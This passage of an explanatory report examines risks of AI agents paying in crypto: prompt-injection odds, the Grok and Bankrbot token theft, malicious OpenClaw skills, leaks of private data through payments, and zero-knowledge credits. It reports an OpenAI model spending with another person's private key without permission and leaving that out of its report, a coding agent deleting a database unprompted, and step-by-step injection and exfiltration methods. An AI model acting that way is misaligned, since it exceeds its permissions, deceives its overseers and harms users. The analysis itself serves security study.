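If each hostile record has a 0.1% chance of fooling the agent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 10%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per record would have to be about 0.01%. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 30,000 independent attacks without a single success, far more than the 1,804 in the Gray Swan benchmark.

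Most records don't contain an attack. If an agent reads 20 profiles a day and one in a thousand contains an attack, it encounters about seven attacks a year. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the agent's chance of being misled in that year is roughly 7%. The share of records that contain attacks matters as much as the model's failure rate, and it would probably rise if many agents held money, because planting text would be more profitable.

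The 63% figure assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Without it, the overall risk could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. If all 100 records contain the same text and the model reacts to it the same way each time, the agent falls for all of them or none, and the risk stays at 1%. The risk reaches 100% if each attack works only when the other 99 fail.

In tests, repeated attacks have succeeded less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack beat that older model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The browser test of Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. Its 29 successful attempts occurred in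 only 10 of the 110 scenarios, whereas they would have covered about 26 if spread at random. Attacks work repeatedly in some situations and never in many others.

Other effects make the simple calculation too optimistic. An attacker who learns from failures will make the hundredth record more likely to succeed than the first, so the chance per record will rise above 1%. Several planted pages can also support each other, for instance by all naming the same fake bridge. And some agents keep notes between sessions. If planted text adds a false note that Alice now uses a new address, it can misdirect every later payment to her. A single hostile record is enough to do this, and a filter that inspects only new web pages would miss the false note afterwards.

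A user who makes a few payments a month to people they know may never encounter a hostile record, and a capable model will probably refuse any that they do. But a thief can put the same text in front of thousands of agents. At a 1% success rate, if 10,000 agents each read one hostile record, the thief can expect to mislead about 100 of them. Whether the agents fail independently affects how much the result varies, but not this average.

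At a given success rate, a user's expected loss depends on how much the agent can spend. The user in the earlier example holds 5,000 USDC and wants to send Alice 10. A 1% chance of losing everything means an expected loss of 50 USDC for each hostile profile the agent reads, five times the payment. If the agent's wallet held only 50 USDC, the expected loss would be 0.50 USDC.

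## Have AI agents lost real money this way?

At least one theft comes close to Buterin's example. On 4 May 2026, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot on X, to publicly post a payment order, and a trading bot called Bankrbot carried it out. The attacker received 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, without stealing a key, and later returned about 80% of the funds. Other cases that look similar have different causes, and a handful of incidents is too few to show how often agents' payments go wrong.

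### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Grok, made by the AI company xAI, replies in public to X users who tag its account. Bankr is a crypto service that lets people send and trade tokens by writing ordinary posts, and Bankrbot is its agent. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr's team said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet and that Bankr does not hold the keys, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet either.

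The fullest account is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The attack relied on a Bankr Club Membership, a token whose presence in Grok's wallet meant Bankrbot would make transfers it otherwise restricted. The attacker then posted a message to Grok that contained Morse code and other odd formatting. Grok replied in public with a plain-English version that tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send DRB tokens to the attacker's address. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order and sent 3 billion DRB over Base, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them.

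The original post has disappeared, so its wording and the importance of the Morse code are uncertain. In the statement BeInCrypto quotes, Bankr confirms that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the transfer instruction, but does not mention Morse code. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) argues that the code made the request look harmless to Grok's safety checks. That is plausible, but a plainly worded request might have worked too.

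Accounts also differ on what the attacker asked for. Rivera Campos says the attacker asked Grok to translate the message, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker also asked Grok to relay it to Bankrbot. If the attacker asked only for a translation, Grok performed an ordinary chatbot task, and the danger came from how Bankrbot interpreted the result. If Grok agreed to relay a payment order, a more cautious chatbot could have refused.

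Reports also conflict over the membership token. BeInCrypto, Rivera Campos and the AI Incident Database report that the attacker sent it to Grok's wallet, but CryptoSlate reports that it was already there. If the attacker sent it, any stranger could widen the permissions of someone else's wallet before robbing it, and Bankr would need to let owners refuse new permissions. Checking the ledger should settle this, because it records which address sent the token.

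Estimates of the tokens' value vary, though nobody disputes how many there were. BeInCrypto put the value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and CryptoSlate put it at $155,000 to $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, contains two different ranges. The thief may have received less than the quoted price implied, because selling billions of tokens at once tends to push the price down.

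0xDeployer, Bankr's pseudonymous founder, said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. The remaining 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000. According to CryptoSlate, some reports described this 20% as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force called the episode theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, a thief who hid his identity better would probably have kept all the money.

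An earlier version of Bankr's agent guarded against this chain of events by ignoring Grok's replies, 0xDeployer said, but that block was lost when the software was rewritten. After the theft, Bankr added a stricter block on Grok's account and pointed owners to optional controls, including a setting that stops the agent from acting on replies on X. The new block covers only Grok's account, so owners of other automated accounts that repeat strangers' words have to find and turn on that setting.

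Someone reportedly exploited the same pair of bots in March 2025, but this is unconfirmed. CryptoSlate, BeInCrypto and Rivera Campos don't mention an earlier theft, and the AI Incident Database's entry doesn't link to one. The old block shows that Bankr expected such an attack, but that is weaker evidence than a record of an earlier theft.

### How it differs from Buterin's example

In both cases, the system treated text that anyone could write as permission to spend, so the attacker didn't need the private key. Bankr's rule that the X account controls the wallet made this easier, because Grok replies to strangers, and anyone who could influence its replies had some control over its money.

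The agent in Buterin's warning, however, is doing a task for its user when it reads a hostile profile and turns against that user. In Grok's case, the attacker was the person asking it for help, and the wallet had no human owner who wanted a payment made or could have confirmed one.

The payment agent's mistake also differed from the one in the ENS example, where the agent confuses a stranger's text with its user's wishes. Bankrbot received an order from the account that controlled the wallet, and its job was to carry out such orders. A model that never obeyed planted text might still have made the payment, because the order's origin did not mark it as a stranger's. Laboratory tests of prompt injection are therefore little help in assessing Bankrbot's part in the failure. Bankr needed a better rule for which posts count as orders, such as the one it had before the rewrite.

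The attacker also chose a target whose balance was visible on the ledger. Someone who plants text in an ENS profile has to wait for an agent to read it and may not know what that agent's wallet holds.

A stranger's message led to a six-figure transfer that neither bot's maker had intended, so such attacks can work outside laboratories. But few people have a wallet that acts on a chatbot's public replies, so the theft is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary user who asks a personal agent to pay a friend.

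### Losses with other causes

Agents can also lose money without reading any planted text. In his 2 April blog post, *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin listed "LLM jailbreaks", his term for prompt injection, separately from "LLM accidents", where the model does harm by mistake. An attacker may also take over an agent's controls or the accounts connected to it. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the loss would still have happened if the model had ignored every planted instruction.

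AI agents probably did lose real money this way in the Binance theft of October 2026. The attackers hijacked an AI tool as one part of a wider intrusion, but experts dispute how much the AI mattered. Because the attackers had valid signatures, the theft is better classed as stolen access. It was in the billions of dollars, so it would make up almost all of any total for "money lost through AI agents" that included it.

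An OpenAI model took funds from a crypto wallet without any outside attacker being involved. On 26 June 2026, the internal research model was working on a crypto trading app and needed to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the model turned to funded wallets after it failed to get free test tokens. It searched 362 wallet addresses that developers had generated and used another person's private key to pay, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

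The tokens had no market value, so this was not a real financial loss, despite headlines about robbery. The incident is still relevant to anyone who keeps a wallet key where an agent can find it. Nobody planted an instruction to take the tokens, so a filter for hostile text would have found nothing to block. The model also left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*), so a user who relied on that report would not have learned of the payment.

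The model in this case found a way to finish its task and used it without permission, so "plain error" describes the case poorly. Giskard, the company that published Rivera Campos's article, also reported an incident outside crypto in April 2026, in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a startup's live database and all its backups, unprompted, in nine seconds. Giskard blamed both the agent's excessive access and its autonomous reasoning. An agent that can freely sign transactions for a wallet could empty it about as fast.

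### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with programs, for doing a particular task. Most skills come from ClawHub, a public registry. A malicious skill resembles planted text, except that the user has installed it. The model is also probably more likely to follow it than text in a stranger's ENS profile, because skills are meant to tell the agent what to do.

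Buterin's April post quotes a claim that "roughly 15% of the skills we've seen contained malicious instructions". Press accounts credited the figure to HiddenLayer, a security company, but the post quotes several critics in a row, and its passage on HiddenLayer doesn't concern skills. It describes how the company's researchers asked OpenClaw to summarize some web pages, one of which contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

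The 15% most likely comes from Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast. In a press release of 4 February, Gen (2026) reported "nearly 15% of the skills seen containing malicious instructions", which closely matches the quoted claim. Gen did not give the number of skills or explain how it judged them, and it used the same release to promote its scanner for malicious skills. A day later, in the Gen article *How to use OpenClaw safely*, Corrons (2026) gave the figure as nearly 15% of OpenClaw skills, a broader claim than 15% of those Gen's researchers had seen. Corrons added that some of the instructions were to download malware or steal data, and that many removed skills quickly reappeared.

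Other companies' counts vary with the definition they use. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found malicious behaviour in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February, and crypto skills were the most abused. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. A much larger share had critical security issues, which can include careless mistakes. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of three automated scanners on the same skills in June, including VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security products.

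| Count | What qualified | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gen, February | Malicious instructions | Nearly 15% of those seen |
| Bitdefender, February | Malicious behaviour | About 17% of those analysed |
| Snyk | A critical security issue | 13.4% of 3,984 |
| Snyk | A confirmed malicious payload | 1.9% of 3,984 |
| Xiong and Zhang, June | A warning from at least one of three scanners | 39% of 61,990 |
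| Xiong and Zhang, June | A warning from all three scanners | 0.7% of 61,990 |
| Xiong and Zhang, June | VirusTotal's label "malicious" | 0.3% of 61,990 |

Most of the warnings in the June data meant only "suspicious". A scanner based on a language model gave that label to 22,862 skills and called just one malicious. But the low figures at the bottom of the table aren't necessarily accurate. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers with security experience judge whether each of 180 sampled skills needed a closer look, which is a broader standard than malice. The best scanner flagged an estimated 61% of the skills that met it, and the worst flagged 22%.

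A single attacker can also raise the share of malicious listings by uploading more copies, which doesn't make any honest skill more dangerous. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that researchers at Koi Security found 341 malicious skills and linked 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, attributes its sample to a few large campaigns.

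The percentage also doesn't measure what share of users installed a malicious skill. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, while the least popular half received 19%. If most malicious skills are obscure copies, users face less risk than the 15% figure suggests, but a single popular malicious skill could do more harm than hundreds of those copies.

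Many of these skills also differ from Buterin's example in how they steal. *MalSkillBench* describes most of its sample as familiar software attacks in a new setting, with aims such as stealing credentials. Mondoo, a security company, describes a skill that posed as a work automation tool, collected login details and sent them to a server disguised as an analytics service. If a skill copies a wallet's private key this way, the thief can sign payments without the agent. These attacks are a good reason to check skills before installing them, but they don't show how often an agent pays the wrong person after reading a profile.

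### Why the incidents don't give a loss rate

Estimating the risk per payment requires knowing how many payments agents made and how many of those the users didn't want. The Grok theft provides neither number. If it was the only theft, Bankrbot's rate would be one in 10,000 if it had made 10,000 payments from posts by then, but one in ten million if it had made ten million.

Known incidents are not a random sample, because conspicuous thefts are more likely to be reported. The Grok theft involved a famous chatbot, a public order and a large transfer that anyone could look up. A user who loses $20 to a planted instruction may blame themselves or never notice, especially if the agent leaves the payment out of its report, as OpenAI's model did. The ledger can't be used to find these missing cases, because it doesn't mark which transactions an agent drafted. Some incidents may also be counted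 more than once. The OECD and the AI Incident Database both have entries for the Grok theft, with different values.

A wallet company could produce better figures by recording the payments its agents made and asking a random sample of users whether they had wanted those payments. It would need to report separate rates for different kinds of agent, such as those that pay only known contacts and those that browse for sellers, and start a new count after major software changes. Bankr's software was more vulnerable to this attack between its rewrite and its repair than before or after, so a single average would describe none of those periods well.

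Even an accurate failure rate per payment could be misleading if the amounts vary widely. If agents made a million payments of $1 each and there was one theft of $174,000, the failure rate would be about one in a million, but the loss would be about 17 cents for every dollar users meant to spend.

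## What do an agent's payments reveal about its user?

If an agent uses one account to pay for ten searches about an illness, a public record links the ten payments, and the seller can read the searches together. The company that runs the agent's model may learn more. Buterin and Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, have proposed prepaid credits that hide which user is paying for each search. The credits, which were still experimental in November 2026, would not hide the content of the searches and would make some fraud checks harder.

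### Ten searches from one account

Suppose a user with numb hands asks an agent what might be wrong. The agent buys ten searches from a medical database, beginning with the symptom and ending with neurologists near the user's town. It pays through x402, an open standard that lets programs pay for web requests, usually in stablecoins.

The ledger shows the two addresses, the amount and the time of an x402 payment, but not the agent's search words. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of AI agents on public blockchains, describes the payment as a USDC transfer that the payer has authorized with a signature, indistinguishable from other transfers of that kind. An observer can still find out who was paid, because anyone can ask a database for a price and receive its payment address in reply. Ten small payments to a medical database within a few minutes suggest a health question.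 If the account's coins came from an exchange that checks identity, the exchange can also link the account to a name. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, warn that others may infer an agent's workflows from its counterparties and timing.

The seller sees the words of each search and the account that paid for it. A search for numb hands reveals little by itself, but followed by searches for multiple sclerosis and for neurologists in a small town, it may be enough to identify a person. The seller can also use the account to connect these searches with whatever the same agent buys next year. *A402* (2026) proposes moving payments off the ledger into channels, where buyer and seller keep a running tally and settle it later. That would hide the separate payments from the public, but the seller would still know that all the searches came through one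 channel.

If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, that company sees the symptoms, all ten searches and their results, even if the agent spreads the searches over several sellers. Buterin applied this to payments in *From Decentralized AI to CROPS AI* (2026), a talk at the ETHMumbai conference in mid-March. He saw no point in using Railgun, a system for private transfers on Ethereum, if users also give Anthropic's servers all their addresses.

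The payment request can also contain text, such as the web address of the search. In x402, this text goes to the seller and to a facilitator, a third party that checks and settles the payment. The facilitator doesn't need to know about the illness, but can learn of it if the web address includes the search words.

### A local agent still calls outside services

On 8 March 2026, three days before his reply to Zeng, Buterin argued that an agent running on the user's own machine still exposes the user if outside services see all its calls. He added that cards and ordinary stablecoins do not hide who pays for them. A card payment passes through companies that know the cardholder's name, and a stablecoin payment records the payer's address on the ledger. Someone who runs the model on a laptop to keep an illness private may therefore still reveal it through the agent's searches.

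Even preparing a payment exposes information about the user. Unchained points out that a wallet normally checks balances and reads contracts through another company's computers, which can then see the user's internet address, location and wallet. An ENS lookup for alice.eth usually goes through another company's computers too.

The user's internet provider can also observe the agent. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a provider could learn from the names of the sites an agent visits and the timing of the visits, without reading any page. A research agent typically visits 70 to 140 sites for one question, in a burst unlike human browsing. The researchers showed a language model five lists of visited sites, each with the question behind it, and asked it to guess the question behind a new list.

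The researchers report recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" of users' prompts. This figure is a similarity score assigned by another model, not the share of questions that the attack reconstructed. On 20 test questions given to the leakiest open-source agent, the guesses scored 0.77 out of 1 for the user's goal and about 0.74 for the type of source, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. An internet provider might learn that someone is researching a treatment without learning which one. Using a week of sessions from invented users, the attack also recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Decoy searches and limits on which sites the agent visits made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

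An agent that buys all its searches from one database would reveal little more than the database's name to the internet provider, but the database would receive every search. Spreading the searches over many specialist sites would reveal less to each seller and more to the internet provider.

### Filtering personal data out of payment requests

In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) built a filter for the text that accompanies x402 payments. The text has three fields, for the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason. Any of them can contain a name or an email address, and the standard doesn't require the seller or the facilitator to delete it. The filter replaces personal data with a placeholder before the agent signs the payment, and blocks the payment if the filter fails.

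Stantchev had no labelled sample of real payments, so he used templates to generate 2,000 sets of the three fields, and 722 of those sets contained personal data. He compared a filter that uses fixed patterns with one that also uses software to recognize names in text.

| Personal data | Items in the test set | Found by patterns | Found with name recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 313 | 100% | 100% |
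| Bank account numbers (IBAN) | 96 | 100% | 100% |
| US social security numbers | 85 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card numbers | 28 | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 32 | 78.1% | 96.9% |
| Names of people | 321 | 0% | 55.1% |
| All items | 875 | 62.5% | 83.4% |

Of the items the better filter flagged, 97.2% were personal data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was 0.898 out of 1. It added at most 5.73 milliseconds in 99% of timed calls, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

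The better filter missed about 145 items, and all but one were names. Name recognition relies on capital letters and surrounding words, and a web address such as "/records/john-smith/summary" has neither. Real traffic could give different results because the test set was in English, the share of payments with personal data was an estimate, and nobody had tried to disguise the data, as a dishonest seller might.

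The filter would protect the ten searches less than its score suggests. It detects identifiers, and "multiple sclerosis" isn't one, so the search words would reach the facilitator unchanged. The seller already has them, because an x402 agent requests the page before it receives the price, and the filter runs only after that. The same account also makes every payment, so an observer can link the payments even if every name is removed from the text.

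### How zero-knowledge credits would work

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, a post from 11 February 2026, Crapis and Buterin propose a way to keep payments from being linked to the user who makes them. In their example, a user deposits 100 USDC and asks a hosted language model 500 questions. The provider knows that each question has been paid for, but cannot tell who paid or whether two questions came from the same person. The method relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

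The user's software first picks a secret number k and computes

ID = Hash(k)

where Hash is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. It sends the deposit D to a smart contract, and the contract adds ID to a public list of depositors.

Each request then uses up one numbered ticket i, starting from 0. The software attaches a proof that it knows the secret behind some ID on the list, without revealing which. The same proof shows that the user can afford the ticket:

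(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

C_max is the most one request can cost, and R is the total of the user's refunds so far. If the patient deposits 1 USDC and a search costs at most 0.10 USDC, the patient can pay for the ten searches with tickets 0 to 9.

A user could still try to spend the same ticket twice. To prevent this, the software computes four more numbers for a request with the message M:

a = Hash(k, i)

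x = Hash(M)

y = k + a · x

Nullifier = Hash(a)

It sends the message, x, y, the nullifier and the proof, but keeps k, a and i secret. The seller records each nullifier. Each new ticket has a different a, and so a different nullifier. Without k, the seller can't tell that two nullifiers come from the same user.

If the user spends one ticket on two different messages, the nullifier repeats and the seller has two points on the same line. It takes two points to determine a line, so the seller can now work out k. Suppose k = 7 and a = 3, though real values are far larger. A message with x = 2 gives y = 13, and one with x = 5 gives y = 22. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so k is 13 − 3 · 2 = 7. Anyone who works out k this way can claim the deposit.

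The cheater loses privacy as well as money, because k is enough to compute the nullifiers of all the user's tickets. The seller could look them up in its records and link every earlier search to the deposit. A bug could expose an honest user in the same way. If an agent lost its connection, reworded the search and resent it with the same ticket, it would have signed two messages with one ticket. Agent software would need to handle retries carefully.

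Refunds are needed because nobody knows the price of a model's answer until the model has written it. After each request, the seller signs a refund for C_max − C_actual. The user keeps the refunds and proves their total in later requests without revealing individual refunds. If each search costs 0.04 USDC, the patient's 1 USDC pays for 23 searches instead of ten. The remaining 0.08 USDC is not enough for another search because it is less than the maximum price.

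The user deposits a second sum, S, as security against other abuse, such as asking a model how to build a weapon. The seller can have the contract destroy S but can't keep the money, so the seller gains nothing by accusing people falsely. The contract publishes each penalty with the nullifier of the offending request, so outsiders can check how often a seller imposes penalties. The original post does not explain how the contract would use a nullifier to find the right deposit, since nullifiers are designed not to be traceable to deposits.

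### What the credits would still reveal

Replies to the post showed other ways to link requests. A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, who posts as omarespejel, pointed out that the seller also sees how long each answer is and how quickly the model produces it. The seller could use such features to group one user's requests even if the nullifiers worked perfectly. The size of the refund is another clue. Under one version of the refund scheme, the seller could have linked all of a user's requests outright, because the software sent back an encrypted total that the seller had signed the time before. Crapis changed the specification so that the total looks different each time.

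The same commenter proposed replacing refunds with a few fixed answer sizes at flat prices. Requests of the same size would then look alike on the bill, and the seller couldn't cheat by understating a refund, which is hard for an anonymous user to dispute. He estimated the extra cost at 20–40%, but later in the *ZK API Usage Credits* thread, Buterin put it at about 100 times, since he needs a budget of over $5 to send requests that cost about a cent on average. A medical database with one price per search wouldn't need refunds, so the credits suit it better than they suit a language model.

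Buterin conceded that the credits need help from other tools and would be "far from perfect" even then. But he argued that they fail gradually. If a seller links 80% of someone's requests by content and timing, the other 20% stay anonymous. With an ordinary account, one identified request exposes the rest. The patient's ten searches would probably be among the 80%, though, because they are all about one illness and happen within minutes of each other. The credits would do more to keep a seller from linking those searches to next month's search for a mortgage.

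The deposit can also expose the user, because it is a public transaction from their address. A commenter noted that even before the first request, observers would know that the person pays for private AI services. If a request follows within minutes and few others have deposited lately, the seller can guess whose it is. Depositing a round sum days in advance would help.

Sellers are also at risk, because a user could make nine requests, deliberately spend a ticket twice, and use the exposed key to reclaim the deposit before the seller collects payment. One commenter suggested delaying such claims so that the seller can file first. Another, who had worked on payment channels for Bitcoin's Lightning network, doubted that a method designed to limit spam is a good way to pay.

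### What mixnets, trusted hardware and local models add

A mixnet passes messages through several relays to hide who sent each one. Without it, the credits provide little privacy, since ten anonymous payments from the same internet address are easy to connect. It also hides which sites the user visits from the internet provider, and Jeong and colleagues assumed in their tests that users had no such protection. But the seller still sees the searches, and if the agent pays from its ordinary account, they can be linked through that account however many relays they pass through. Timing can also be used to match the traffic entering the relays with the traffic leaving them. Omarespejel cited research that did this on Tor, a widely used relay network, with about 96% accuracy.

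Trusted hardware protects the content of a request from the company that runs the model. A special part of a chip decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The user's software must check that statement, or it has no evidence that the hardware is there. Buterin wrote in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that people break such hardware "all the time", though he still thinks it greatly reduces leaks. For this protection to work, the model must run on the trusted hardware itself. In the thread, Buterin assumed a service that forwards requests to OpenAI or Anthropic, and trusted hardware at that service doesn't stop either company from reading the requests it receives. Encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it would remove the need to trust the chip,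 but Buterin considers it far too slow for now.

With a local model, the user's description of the symptoms can stay on the laptop. Buterin ran a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5 35B, at 90 tokens (roughly, word pieces) per second on a laptop with a high-end graphics chip. It wrote simple programs well but failed at a harder cryptographic one, which he then sent to Claude. He also keeps about a terabyte of reference material on his machine so that the agent searches the web less often. If that material covers numb hands, the agent can skip some of the ten searches and reveal less about the user.

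When the local model isn't good enough, it can remove private details and send only the hard part of the question to a stronger model. For example, it could send a question about causes of numb hands without the user's name, town or wallet address. But it can't remove the symptom and still get a useful answer, and a small model may not detect that an unusual combination of symptoms identifies someone.

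### Leaking data through the transactions

A misled agent can also use payments to send private data to an attacker. An Ethereum address is 20 bytes long, and an agent can send coins to any 20 bytes, whether or not anyone holds a key for them. "Multiple sclerosis" has 18 characters, so an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to write the diagnosis as an address and pay a tiny amount to it. The attacker could then read the diagnosis on the public ledger. Railgun hides who is paying, but Buterin said at ETHMumbai that every withdrawal from it to a new address could leak 20 bytes this way. A private key is 32 bytes long, so two payments could publish a whole key.

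Transactions can also carry calldata, extra bytes that normally tell a smart contract what to do but could hold pages of text. The amount can encode data too, since ether has 18 decimal places and the digits below one ether can hold about seven bytes. In his April post, Buterin therefore advised limiting calldata, amounts and the number of transactions, in addition to setting a daily spending limit. The spending limit alone wouldn't help, because payments that carry data can be almost worthless.

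Such limits reduce the leak but don't stop it. A wallet that refused calldata, rounded every amount to a whole dollar and allowed five payments a day could still leak 100 bytes a day through the addresses, which is too little for a long document but enough for three private keys. Short secrets are safer where a paying agent can't read them. Buterin suggested something similar for private messages, which only a model without internet access would see.

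He was discussing a local model that leaks data on purpose, which he thought much less likely than an accidental leak. Planted text makes a deliberate leak a little more plausible, since the model needn't be malicious. Still, an attacker will often have an easier route than the ledger. Stantchev describes a seller that tells the agent to include the user's details in the payment's text fields, and an agent with no rule against this complies.

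### Fraud checks and legal compliance

A bank notices fraud partly by comparing a payment with the customer's earlier ones. A seller that accepts zero-knowledge credits can't make that comparison, because the credits are meant to prevent it. The seller can punish a single request that breaks its rules, but it would struggle to notice someone who splits a forbidden question into 20 harmless ones.

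Zhang and colleagues describe the conflict as one between accountability and privacy. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, expects crypto businesses to have controls against it, and the survey concludes that these businesses need to know and screen the other party to a transaction. One critic in the credits thread argued that such rules would prevent OpenAI from adopting the scheme, and that society would not tolerate anonymous agents selling to each other. Another asked how a seller would handle W-9 forms, which US businesses use to collect taxpayer numbers.

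Another commenter suggested a "proof of innocence", based on earlier work by Buterin and others, that would let users show they comply with the rules without giving up their privacy. That may satisfy a seller worried about stolen coins, but a W-9 requires a name and a taxpayer identification number, which a proof about the coins can't supply. The public deposit, which critics of the scheme's privacy dislike, is useful for this because a business could screen the depositor once, at the start, and leave later requests anonymous.

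Public payments are also limited as evidence, because the ledger doesn't record why a transfer happened. An investigator who wants to know whether planted text misled an agent needs the agent's own logs, which the user can keep even when payments are private. Private payments mainly hinder an investigation by making stolen money harder to trace.

Some critics thought few people would want the credits. One called them "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that people who care about privacy will run their own models. A supporter replied that the hardware to run a top model costs around $50,000, and expected small privacy-minded resellers to adopt the scheme long before OpenAI or Google.

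### What was available by late 2026

In March, ChainCatcher's *Vitalik wrote a proposal teaching you how to secretly use AI large models* (2026) described the credits as still in the research stage. A team building on Zeko, a blockchain system, had posted a demonstration in the thread but left out the anonymous rate limits and penalties because they would have made the proofs slower and more complex. By 5 November the project was called zkAPI, and *zkAPI Turns Private API Billing Into a Proof and Settlement Test* (Smith, 2026) still described it as experimental.

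A simpler system, the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* app, already exists. It gives the user a new access key for each chat session. The issuer signs the key without seeing it, so it can later recognize its own signature but can't tell which user it signed for. The model's provider can't link one session to another or to the user. But requests within a session share a key, so the provider could still link ten searches made in one chat.

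Other developers decided they didn't need this much privacy. One team reported in the credits thread that its customers pay once through x402 and then sign each later request with the same wallet. The ledger then shows one payment instead of ten, but the seller can link all the requests to that wallet. The team considered this acceptable because its users want continuity.

Stantchev has released his payment filter as open-source software. Tools that hide where requests come from are less developed. Devcon's *Vitalik Buterin & Roger Dingledine on Integrating Tor into Ethereum* (2026) quotes Buterin on an Ethereum Foundation effort to put Tor into the Ethereum ecosystem "pretty much everywhere". In April, his own agent still lacked a search tool that used Tor or anything like it. Unchained reported on three planned privacy upgrades for Ethereum, none of which was live at the time. One of them,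 Kohaku, would hide a wallet's lookups from the companies that answer them.

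## Who wants agents to pay in crypto, and where does Buterin differ?

Crypto companies want AI agents to pay in crypto. In the week of Buterin's warning, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Binance founder Changpeng Zhao predicted that agents would make more payments than people. Their case is strongest for payments of a few cents, which cards handle badly. By autumn 2026 agents were making such payments, but the sums were tiny and much of the recorded traffic was artificial. Buterin also expects agents to pay for things, but he differs over privacy and over large sums, which he wants a person to approve.

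### The case from Armstrong and Zhao

On 9 March 2026, Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, wrote on X that more agents than humans would "very soon" be making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable. FinTech Weekly (2026) explained his reasoning that an agent can't pass the identity checks banks have to run on customers, but a wallet needs only a private key, which software can generate. Zhao said the same week that agents could make millions of times as many payments as people and would probably use crypto.

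Both men have a commercial interest in agents paying in crypto. Coinbase introduced x402, the standard that most of these payments follow, and incubated Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. Zhao made his fortune from a crypto exchange. On the day of Armstrong's post, Fortune (2026) quoted Bloomberg's observation that the stablecoin industry was using agent payments "to justify the entire infrastructure buildout". These interests are a reason to check each step of the argument, but they don't make any step false.

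The prediction about numbers could mean that paying agents will outnumber paying people, or that agents will make more payments than people. The first is a long way off. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 16,892 buyers using x402 on Base in the 30 days to early August, and some of those may be ordinary scripts rather than agents.

The second could come true without meaning much, because software can make payments very cheaply. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million x402 payments in their study for about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each. The value of the payments is harder to inflate and much less impressive. In May, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $73 million in agent payments over the previous year, which is about $5 for every $1 million of the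 $14.5 trillion that Visa processes annually.

Armstrong is right that software can hold a private key without anyone's permission, but someone still has to supply the agent's money. Usually a developer puts stablecoins in the agent's wallet, and the developer may well have bought them at an exchange that checks identities. In that case, the exchange has already checked the developer's identity before the agent receives the money. In a separate article, FinTech Weekly objected that Armstrong's argument also leaves out what happens when an agent with a wallet makes a mistake or an attacker exploits it.

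### Paying with the owner's card

An agent can pay through a bank without having its own account, just as an office assistant can order supplies on the company's card. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several products that let agents buy things through their users' bank accounts or existing payment networks. According to Dune, Visa has built a tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line, and more than 20 European banks were piloting it. MEXC reported that Mastercard and Google had developed a system for tracking agents' purchases. So Armstrong's point about bank accounts is true of the agent itself, but it gives the agent's owner little reason to choose crypto.

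Fees are a better reason. Jin and colleagues cite the standard US online rate of the payment company Stripe, which is 2.9% plus $0.30. The fee on a payment of p dollars is therefore

0.029p + 0.30

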